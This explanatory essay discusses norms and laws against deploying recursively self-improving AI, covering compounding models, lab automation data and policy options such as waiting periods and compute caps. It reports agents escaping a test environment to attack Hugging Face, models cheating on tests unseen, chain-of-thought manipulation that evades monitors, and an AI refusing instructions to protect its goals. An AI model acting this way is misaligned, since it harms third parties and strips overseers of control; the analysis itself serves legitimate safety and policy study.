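# Norms against deploying AI systems that improve themselves: what they would have to prohibit and whether labs and states could adopt them

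## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would count as a norm against deploying it?

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. In a simple case, an AI system helps a lab's staff find a better way to train models. The lab uses the method to build a stronger model, then uses that model to look for the next improvement. If the stronger model finds it sooner than its predecessor would have, progress speeds up from one round to the next.

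Recursive self-improvement was a thought experiment for decades. By late 2026, the leading AI companies were handing a growing share of their research to AI systems. Some people inside and outside those companies wanted a norm against taking this as far as recursive self-improvement, meaning a shared expectation that nobody would deploy it, at least until certain conditions were met. What the norm would prohibit depends on how the process works and what counts as deploying it.

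### How the loop works

The classic argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit that condition, but Gizmodo printed the full sentence in an account of Good's life.

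Good's argument begins with a machine that already outperforms people at everything. It leaves open how much each improvement helps with the next and how fast the remaining problems get harder. The loop in a real lab can involve many people and systems, whereas Good's argument suggests one machine designing another or one program rewriting its own code. In the lab, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) propose changes and write the code. Automated tests score the results, researchers pick the promising ones, and a large computer cluster trains the new model, which then replaces the old one in everyone's tools. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) therefore treats recursive self-improvement as a property of the whole research system, including its people and computers.

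Burtsev also says that the loop feeds on itself when a small advance in AI capability raises the productivity of later research more than it makes the next advance harder to find.

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much the advance would boost later research if the lab could use it fully, and $\chi$ is the fraction of that boost, between 0 and 1, that remains after testing, approval and training. $\sigma$ measures how much harder the next advance has become. Suppose an advance could make research 10 percent more productive and half of that boost remains, a gain of 5 percent. If the next advance is 4 percent harder to make, the ratio is 1.25 and the benefit grows with each round. If it is 8 percent harder, the ratio is about 0.6 and the benefit shrinks toward zero.

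This model is deliberately simple, and Burtsev offers its scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. Still, some of its implications matter for anyone drafting a limit. The loop can compound even with people involved at many steps, provided they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. Fast progress is poor evidence of whether the loop is compounding, because extra computers or staff can speed up research without changing the ratio. A longer delay between an improvement and its use in a new model slows the compounding but does not stop it. Labs also learn from one another, so two labs can compound together even if neither would alone. For example, if each lab's own loop has a ratio of 0.7 and each gains 0.4 from the other's advances, the pair together reaches 1.1, but this would go undetected under a rule that assessed each lab separately.

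The compounding may also stop by itself. In Burtsev's model, the ratio falls below 1 again as researchers use up the opportunities within a given approach. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) likewise expect friction to eventually slow runaway growth, producing an S-shaped curve, but they add that nobody knows at what point growth in AI research will slow.

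### Degrees of automation

AI can take part in AI research as an assistant, as the leader of a project, or as the whole research staff.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example of assistance in *When AI builds itself*. A routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little background. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates the same work would have taken a person two to three days. The engineer had chosen the problem, and Claude's job was to fix it.

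AI systems led the research in a project from April 2026. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the tests and shared findings with one another. They closed 97 percent of the gap over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. People still picked the question and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

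In a closed loop, AI systems propose, build, test and adopt improvements without human involvement. Small closed loops exist, such as AIDE², which *ReSI* (2026) describes. It revises an AI research agent in rounds, each starting from the last accepted version. That is far from training a new frontier model, and Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". AI research is only partly automated. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to figures that Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

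Many arrangements fall between a human-led project and a closed loop. OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

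Another way to grade automation is by who checks the improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers partly on this basis. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews every change. With a human "on the loop", an automatic signal such as a test suite judges the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what goes into use. In a closed loop, nobody reviews the changes. Nearly all the papers fall into the middle group. Chen and colleagues also separate systems that improve against a fixed outside standard from systems that can rewrite the standard itself. Their main safety concern is a closed-loop system that can rewrite its standard, because it could change what counts as "better" without anyone reviewing the change.

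People disagree about how much of the process must be automated to count as recursive self-improvement. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer attended a workshop in October 2026 whose participants soon found that they meant different things by the term. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) asks whether it still applies if people do some of the steps, which he thinks is already happening, or if they only supply hardware and approve proposals. Approval can become a formality. If a judge hesitates to overrule a simple program that rates a defendant as high-risk, a researcher will find it harder still to overrule a superhuman system that recommends its successor.

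OpenAI has used the term in both a wide and a narrow sense. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI development accelerated by AI. In September, OpenAI's Lehane described AI agents doing several days' worth of skilled research work and added that this "is not recursive self-improvement". Both statements can be true, but a ban using the wide sense would outlaw OpenAI's current practice, while a ban using the narrow sense would not yet affect anyone.

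Distinguishing the claims made about recursive self-improvement is easier than agreeing on a definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three claims: that AI assists AI research, that the gains strengthen that assistance, and that the process has become autonomous. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the next. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, makes a similar point about Anthropic's own measurements. He argues that handing tasks to AI does not automate the whole process, and that automating the process need not make progress faster. He still thinks regulating the closed loop would be better than limiting computing power, because that is the point at which people could lose control of the process.

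### What "deploying" can mean

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs score well on some measure. This takes enormous amounts of processing power, or compute, which in practice comes from warehouses full of specialised chips running for weeks or months. When training ends, the company has a file of weights that it can copy and run as often as its computers allow. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

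Release means making the model available to people outside the company, usually as a paid service that leaves the weights on the company's machines. Some developers also publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Internal deployment means using the model for real work inside the company that built it, including work on the next model.

A model's internal use and its release can happen at different times. Anthropic's chart of code output per engineer, for instance, marks the start of internal access to its Claude Mythos Preview model separately from the model's release. Lehane writes that, for its Astra model, OpenAI introduced a mandatory test of whether the model behaves as intended before wider use within the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists development, storage, use and deployment separately as possible sources of severe harm.

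Deploying a product usually means putting it on the market. But a lab could run the entire self-improvement loop without releasing any model, by using each one internally to develop its successor. A norm against "deploying" self-improving AI therefore has to cover internal deployment to apply to this loop.

### Norms, commitments and laws

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, which people uphold through disapproval and reputation whether or not a law backs it. It applies to everyone in the relevant group, including those who never agreed to it. One sign that a norm exists is that people who break it hide the fact or make excuses. A voluntary commitment covers only the company that makes it, and the company can usually revise or withdraw it. A law binds everyone it covers and lets a court or regulator punish violations.

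In its September account of its research, OpenAI said it was publishing its figures partly to "encourage a norm of public disclosure". It also said it planned to keep reporting its progress towards recursive self-improvement, and argued that it and other companies should be required to do so. If OpenAI stopped publishing, it would break its word, but it would break a norm only if other labs, their staff and the public had come to expect such reports from every lab.

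Voluntary commitments can grow into a norm, and then into law. When several rivals make the same promise, outsiders begin to ask why the remaining company has not, and the commitments start to work as a norm. Legislators can then write the practice into law with less resistance, because the companies already follow it. Lehane hopes for something like this with a framework for reporting incidents of AI misbehaviour, which OpenAI is starting on its own and wants federal rules to draw on. He describes a similar path between levels of government, which he calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching safety laws, these become the national standard in practice, and Congress eventually adopts it. Laws can also shape voluntary practice, since companies sometimes adopt a legal standard in places where it does not bind them.

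The wording of a statement often shows which of these its author has in mind. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that no one should deploy superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, without being able to control it. That has the form of a norm because it applies to everyone. Lehane's sentence on fully autonomous self-improvement is harder to classify: "We should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely." This is a commitment if "we" means OpenAI and a proposed norm if it means humanity.

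### Weak and strong precaution

Lehane's "unless and until" also matches the strong form of the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental policy about how to act under uncertainty. In the weak form, a lack of certainty about a serious danger is no reason to delay action against it. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, has a well-known version of this form, limited to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. The strong form shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to go ahead with an activity, who must first show that it is safe. Drug licensing works roughly this way.

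Applied to self-improving AI, the weak form supports preparing before the evidence is complete. Labs could measure how much of their research AI does, report incidents, and develop ways to check whether a rival has slowed down, all while continuing development. Anthropic takes a similar position. It says the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and it commits to helping build the means to do so. Under the strong form, a lab would have to wait to close the loop, or to reach some earlier stage, until it had met the burden of proof.

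The strong form is more demanding and requires a standard of proof, which is hard to write when the people writing it disagree about the danger. At the October workshop, organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer's group had to list concrete conditions under which it would make sense to proceed. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Conitzer thinks the answers diverged so widely because the participants had different outcomes in mind, from a more powerful version of today's AI to something people could not understand at all.

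Holding back could also slow safety research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research and help solve the problems that make the process dangerous. Someone who accepts that argument may still want a strong rule on the closed loop, while allowing AI systems to do safety research under supervision.

A norm therefore has to be more specific than a call for caution. Anthropic observes that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A norm against deploying self-improving AI would likewise need to define which act it forbids, whether it binds a handful of leading labs or anyone with enough compute, how long it lasts, and who enforces it.

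## Why restrict self-improving AI before it has done serious harm?

Societies have mostly written safety rules after accidents, once they knew what had gone wrong. People who want to limit self-improving AI in advance worry that an accident could leave nobody able to write the rules. Whether that justifies acting now depends on how much AI research AI systems already do, how quickly self-improvement could accelerate, and what people could still do once it had.

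### How much AI research AI already does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines that reached production and that it could trace to Claude. Its leaders have given figures of 90 percent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not quality.

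Leading research is harder than writing the code for it. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. On that measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, whose index gives more weight to tasks that take people longer and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

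A lab can hand over a lot of work to AI without getting much faster. In August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The evaluation nonprofit METR later put the company's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

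OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff. Before June, they had run for less time than the staff worked. Running time is a weak measure because an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. Success rates are more informative, and OpenAI published new ones in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

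The agents' ability varies greatly by task. According to Udinmwen, they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). As of August, researchers were delegating very little high-level planning to them. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and attributed a sample of the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model to people. But they said OpenAI's Codex agent had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first stage of training, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

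Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement on 129 moments it had picked because one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. It picked the step from the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and the step from Claude Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

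Most of these figures come from companies that sell the models. In November, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran its own test of six models on the kind of work its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities.

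Models that miss that standard can still be useful. A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models they tested, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of Epoch's grading criteria. Epoch's work also differs from much of a lab's, where agents can often run an automatic test to check whether their code works.

### When the loop speeds up and when it dies out

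A lab could automate half of its research without starting a self-reinforcing loop. In Burtsev's model, the loop compounds only while $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$, the ratio of feedback to growing difficulty, exceeds 1. Nobody has measured this ratio, and Burtsev notes that the existing evidence does not separate the effects of feedback and difficulty.

The model does put an upper limit on how fast the compounding can go. However much effort a lab makes, an improvement cannot help to produce further ones until the lab has built it into a system that its researchers use. If $\tau$ is the length of that cycle, the extra progress from an improvement can grow at a rate of at most

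$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\ln \mathcal{R}_{AI}}{\tau}$$

A loop that has only just begun to compound would look like ordinary progress, because each cycle multiplies the extra progress by the ratio at most. If a cycle takes six months, the extra progress could double every six months with a ratio of 2. With a ratio of 1.25, doubling would take at least 19 months, and with a ratio of 1.05 about seven years.

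Burtsev also ran the model with feedback of different strengths. He placed AGI, meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, halfway between today's ability and the limit of the current approach to AI. He placed superintelligence four-fifths of the way. Without feedback, the model reaches AGI in 24 years, a figure he based on surveys of experts.

| Strength of feedback | Highest ratio reached | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
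|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a feedback strength of 0.5, the loop never compounds, but the feedback still saves decades. With a strength of 3, the ratio barely passes 1 and drops back before AGI arrives, but the lead gained lasts. Stronger feedback has its largest effect after AGI, when it shortens the wait for superintelligence from decades to about five months. Any compounding eventually ends, but a new model architecture could raise the limit and restart it.

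The dates in the table are assumptions, and some people in the labs expect events to move much faster. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw at least a 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

### Misuse

Misuse occurs when a person uses a capable system for a harmful purpose. Anthropic's examples include a government that watches its whole population and a propaganda campaign that tailors its message to each individual. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned of engineered pathogens and of models that already surpass people at breaking into computer systems.

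Self-improvement would give a criminal a stronger tool and defenders less time to prepare for it. But an equally strong model built slowly by people would be just as useful to the criminal. The obvious protection is to control what people can do with the model. A company can refuse dangerous requests, check who its customers are and cut off those who abuse the service, and the police can pursue the person responsible.

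That protection is weaker if the person runs the lab, or the government that controls it. A lab that used its best model only to build better ones could gain a great deal of power over everyone else. Partly to avoid this imbalance, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard thinks labs should make self-improvement as widely available as possible (quoted in Willison, 2026). Wider access would also help outsiders who want to do harm, so fear of misuse can be a reason either to widen access or to restrict it.

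### Loss of control

People can lose control of an AI system even if nobody has bad intentions. Suppose a model has a rare tendency to cheat on tests when it predicts the cheating will go unnoticed. The lab uses it to write training data for its successor, design the successor's tests and check the code. The successor could pick up the tendency from the data, and the tests might not reveal it. The successor then does the same work for the next model, and is better at hiding what it does.

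Whether such flaws spread depends on how many of them people catch. If each flaw in one model leads to two in the next, and people find and fix 60 percent of those, 0.8 remain for every original flaw, and the number falls with each generation. If people catch only 40 percent, 1.2 remain, and after ten generations there are about six times as many flaws as at the start. Real flaws are harder to count, but a faster loop makes the worse case more likely because people have to check more work in less time.

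Checking what AI systems do is already getting harder. Anthropic says its agents produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, so a copy of Claude now also reviews every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Labs also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Kahn reports that Pachocki considers this method increasingly unreliable, because advanced models can manipulate what they write and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing out any reasoning.

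Anthropic describes one possible future in which today's rare misbehaviour compounds as models build their successors, until people lose control of the models. In a better future, the models find solutions that people have missed, or are wise enough to stop. Anthropic admits that people may be unable to build the tools they would need to work out which future they were heading for.

Loss of control is a stronger reason than misuse for acting early, because it could leave people unable to correct the mistake, and a rule written afterwards would then be useless. After most misuse, a society can still prosecute the offenders and fix or withdraw the product. Some misuse would also be irreversible, such as the release of an engineered plague, but a rule against self-improvement would be an indirect way to prevent it.

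Evidence of danger might also come late. Self-improvement looks like ordinary progress when it first begins to compound, and the tests used to track it are not keeping up. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview handled tasks of at least 16 hours, because its test could barely measure anything longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. International systems for checking compliance have taken decades to build, so if people waited for clear proof of danger before starting to build one, they could run out of time.

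Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, draws the same conclusion from uncertainty about alignment, the problem of getting models to reliably do what people intend. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

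Labs have also struggled to show that the risk is low. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The risk may still have been low, but under the strong form of the precautionary principle, a lab with only a weak argument for safety would have to hold back.

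On its own, this reasoning would justify restricting almost any new technology, since we can imagine a scenario in which almost any of them causes an irreversible disaster. It therefore matters which parts of the scenario people have seen happen.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kahn describes the attack as autonomous. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a computing service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts) on the latest models it meant to deploy. Some of this work later resumed under tighter controls.

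The attack is good evidence that agents at a leading lab can get past its safeguards and do harm nobody asked for. The damage to OpenAI's research infrastructure is especially relevant because a lab uses that infrastructure to train and test its next models. Agents that can tamper with it could in principle affect their successors.

Neither OpenAI nor Kahn reports that the agents tried to do so. Nothing in their accounts suggests that the agents were improving themselves or that a flaw passed from one model to another. People noticed the problem, switched systems off and changed the safeguards, so they kept control. The episode supports the claim that a lab's checks can miss flaws, but it is not evidence that flaws compound.

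### Bottlenecks in compute and experiments

Many sceptics think self-improvement would run into limits long before it became dangerous. Research requires experiments, which need chips, electricity and time. A thousand AI systems doing research on one shared computer cluster may spend most of their time waiting to use it.

Speeding up one part of a process also has a limited effect on the whole, a principle called Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double its speed. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and it says compute may become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company's computing power had also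 grown considerably since 2025.

AI can loosen some of these limits. In a video for investors that Willison transcribed in November, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company do more with the same chips. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of compute can train a model that used to need 100. The multipliers stack, so a second fourfold multiplier would cut that to about 6 units. Brown expects Claude to eventually discover them entirely by itself. He also said Anthropic's Mythos model had got Claude running on a new type of chip in three days, a job that used to take dozens of engineers months.

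Brown wanted his audience to buy shares, and finding a multiplier also takes experiments. Still, the rate of progress can change even if the supply of chips is fixed. In Burtsev's model, a hardware shortage delays the use of more capable systems but does not by itself bring the ratio below 1. Anthropic accepts that progress could stall, for example if chips run short or if good research judgement needs a new idea. It thinks this is unlikely because none of its measures has levelled off yet.

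Bottlenecks probably give people more time. But one of them is human review, and a lab in a hurry could speed up by letting AI systems approve their own changes with nobody checking them. Anyone who expects human review to keep progress slow is therefore assuming that labs will keep that review in place, which is the restraint a norm would require.

### Whether AI systems would want better successors

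In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI system would have the same reason to fear an improved version of itself as people have to fear an AI more capable than they are. The improved system might have different goals and the power to pursue them. Unless the original system knew how to make the new one share its goals, it could end up powerless or replaced. Salib concludes that a system clever enough to see this would refuse to build its successor.

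The argument usefully corrects the assumption that any intelligent machine would automatically seek more intelligence. But it applies only to a system that has lasting goals of its own and understands the danger before it can help build a successor. Today's agents do AI research because people tell them to. An agent can speed up a piece of training code without having any view about the model the code will eventually produce, and thousands of such tasks can add up to a new model.

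Salib's reason for restraint would also disappear if the AI system worked out how to pass on its goals, because it could then build a successor that served those goals, whether or not people shared them. A system that protected itself by refusing its developers' instructions would already be hard to control, even if its refusal slowed the self-improvement loop.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because companies and public services had to reorganise to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, which would leave people time to notice problems and fix them. They would rather make society resilient than restrict AI, since strict limits could leave it in the hands of a few companies.

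The view that change will be slow outside the labs has plenty of support. Anthropic itself says that faster research would not reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades, and that most people's lives would still change at the speed of existing institutions. The Epoch test also shows that a model can score high on a benchmark without being a competent employee.

Adoption inside the labs, however, has been quick. Claude's share of Anthropic's new code went from a few percent to more than 80 percent in about fifteen months. Loss of control could begin there, before the rest of the economy had adopted the models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack did not depend on Hugging Face adopting them. The normal-technology view gives good reason to doubt that AI will transform everything at once, and it counts against a broad halt to development. It is a weaker objection to a narrow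 limit on the closed loop, which Narayanan himself considers a better target for regulation than computing power.

### The cost of waiting

Delay also harms people if faster research would have produced a cure or prevented an attack. OpenAI expects automated research to help with safety research, make advanced AI cheaper for people everywhere, and help protect critical infrastructure. Pachocki considers the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this argument circular because it proposes more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. OpenAI concedes that safety research may not keep pace.

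The benefits lost to a limit would depend on how much it covered. A rule against closed loops would leave existing models in use, and these can already do a great deal. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than people could patch them. In such cases, a better model would do little good until people caught up. Similarly, a new drug has to go through trials however quickly an AI system designs it.

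A narrow limit would not leave a lab's computers idle either. In August 2026, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power it gave to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Its researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. The restriction therefore disrupted less of the lab's work, but limiting one model may also do little to slow a lab as a whole.

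The case for accepting some delay is that it is easier to recover from than a loss of control. If a limit turns out to have been unnecessary, people can lift it and make up much of the lost progress, although this will not help those who died waiting for a treatment. A loss of control may be irreversible. But this argument assumes that the limit is temporary. Without agreed conditions for lifting it, the limit could last indefinitely, and the benefits of self-improving AI would be lost for good.

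## Should the limit fall on release, on use inside the lab, or on all development?

For each new model, a lab buys computing power, trains the model, uses it in its own research and sells it to customers. A limit could apply to the sale, the model's use in research, the computing power used for research, or all development of stronger models. The choice matters because a limit on one of these can leave the self-improvement loop running through another.

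### Release to the public

Most product safety rules apply when a product goes on sale. For AI, such a rule might require tests before release, or forbid the release of models above some level of ability. It would keep a dangerous model away from most people who want to misuse it, and make the model harder to copy because rivals could not train their own systems on its answers.

A lab could obey a limit on release and still run the whole self-improvement loop on models the public never saw. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, write that AI companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), compared Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on an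 index of capabilities. The gap grew to 5.4 points when he allowed for the period when the public had lost access to Anthropic's Fable model.

A rule on release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the OpenAI models that carried it out were unreleased. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) concludes that requirements tied to public deployment do not address the risks of automated AI research. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) likewise argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

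A ban on release could speed up the self-improvement loop for a while, because the lab could run experiments on computers that would have served customers. It would lose revenue and eventually struggle to pay for new chips, but a lab with patient investors might accept the lost revenue for a year or two. Meanwhile, the gap between its models and everyone else's would widen. Fist and Khan worry that such a gap could give a single company a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion.

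Brinton would instead let labs use only publicly released models for their research. A model too dangerous to sell would also be considered too dangerous to use in building its successor. He accepts that this would not slow progress enough by itself. It would also give labs a reason to release models sooner, which is a problem if the models are easy to misuse.

### Use inside the lab

The most direct way to interrupt the loop is to restrict which models may work on the next model. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would do this, but it would also outlaw much routine work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that AI companies have for years used models for mundane tasks such as writing code to filter data. He thinks no company should allow the other extreme, a closed loop.

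Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a waiting period to separate the two. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a lab could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could then lengthen the wait.

A California bill, SB 27, contains a similar mechanism. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), during the wait the lab could continue training the model, test it, sell it to customers and use it for safety and security work. The lab could not have the model do frontier research, or use anything the model generated to improve the design or training of frontier models.

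A waiting period can therefore do the reverse of a rule on release, letting customers use a new model from the first day while the lab's own researchers have to use an older one. In August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggested a wait of about nine months in *How to pace the US frontier*, partly so that the public would see what a model could do before the lab used it to build a stronger one. The wait would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or give its successor the wrong goals.

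How much a waiting period restricts a lab depends on how often the lab produces new models. Suppose it finishes one every 56 days. With a 14-day wait, researchers use the previous model for the first 14 days and the new one for the remaining 42, or 75 percent of the cycle. With a 60-day wait, they can't use a model until four days after its successor is finished, so only older models can help build that successor.

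Those predecessors may still be very capable, so research goes on. In Burtsev's model, a wait slows the compounding but doesn't necessarily stop it. If the ratio stays at 1.25, adding 60 days to a six-month cycle lengthens the minimum doubling time from 19 months to about 25, and adding nine months lengthens it to about 47.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect with a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project. It found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Anthropic will adopt a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Amodei had hoped that slowing down could buy "an extra year or two". The estimated delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait with an AI model that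 is only slightly worse.

Gould and Bostock's figures depend on assumptions about how fast AI would improve. The faster it improves, the further behind a 60-day-old model is, and the more a lab loses by waiting. The AI Futures Project thinks this could make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid, since the rule will make little difference if they are right.

A waiting period also needs a definite start. Labs save many versions of a model during training, known as checkpoints, and a lab could try to start the period with an unfinished one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the lab file a short fingerprint of each checkpoint's exact weights with an auditor. For a fixed number of days afterwards, perhaps 10 at first and later as many as 90, the lab could use that checkpoint only for safety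 testing. It could continue training the model in the meantime. If the wait also blocked training, labs would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also accumulate better methods during the wait, then apply them all at once when it ended.

Lifland and colleagues worry most about small models. SB 27 exempts any model trained with less than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below this limit could outperform the older, larger models a lab would otherwise have to use. The lab could do its research with the small model and avoid the wait.

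A lab could also get help from its customers. If a startup not covered by the rule bought access to the newest model and used it for AI research, the lab could learn the results. Preventing this would require restricting what customers do with the model or what the lab may learn from them, which would extend the rule well beyond the lab.

### Computing power for research

A research compute cap limits the share of a lab's computing power that may go to developing new frontier models. The share includes training, experiments and running the AI agents that do research. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, while 51 percent serves customers. Unlike a ban on release, the cap lets the company earn money from the compute it takes away from research.

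The AI Futures Project has suggested a much tighter limit. At least 70 percent of a lab's compute would serve outside customers and 25 percent would go to safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. This would be hard to enforce because safety research and capability research overlap, and a regulator knows less than the lab about which is which. The proposal would therefore require the lab to publish the results of its safety work and most of the code. If the lab disguised capability research as safety research, it would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. If it had to reveal too much, however, it might keep its best methods out of the safety experiments.

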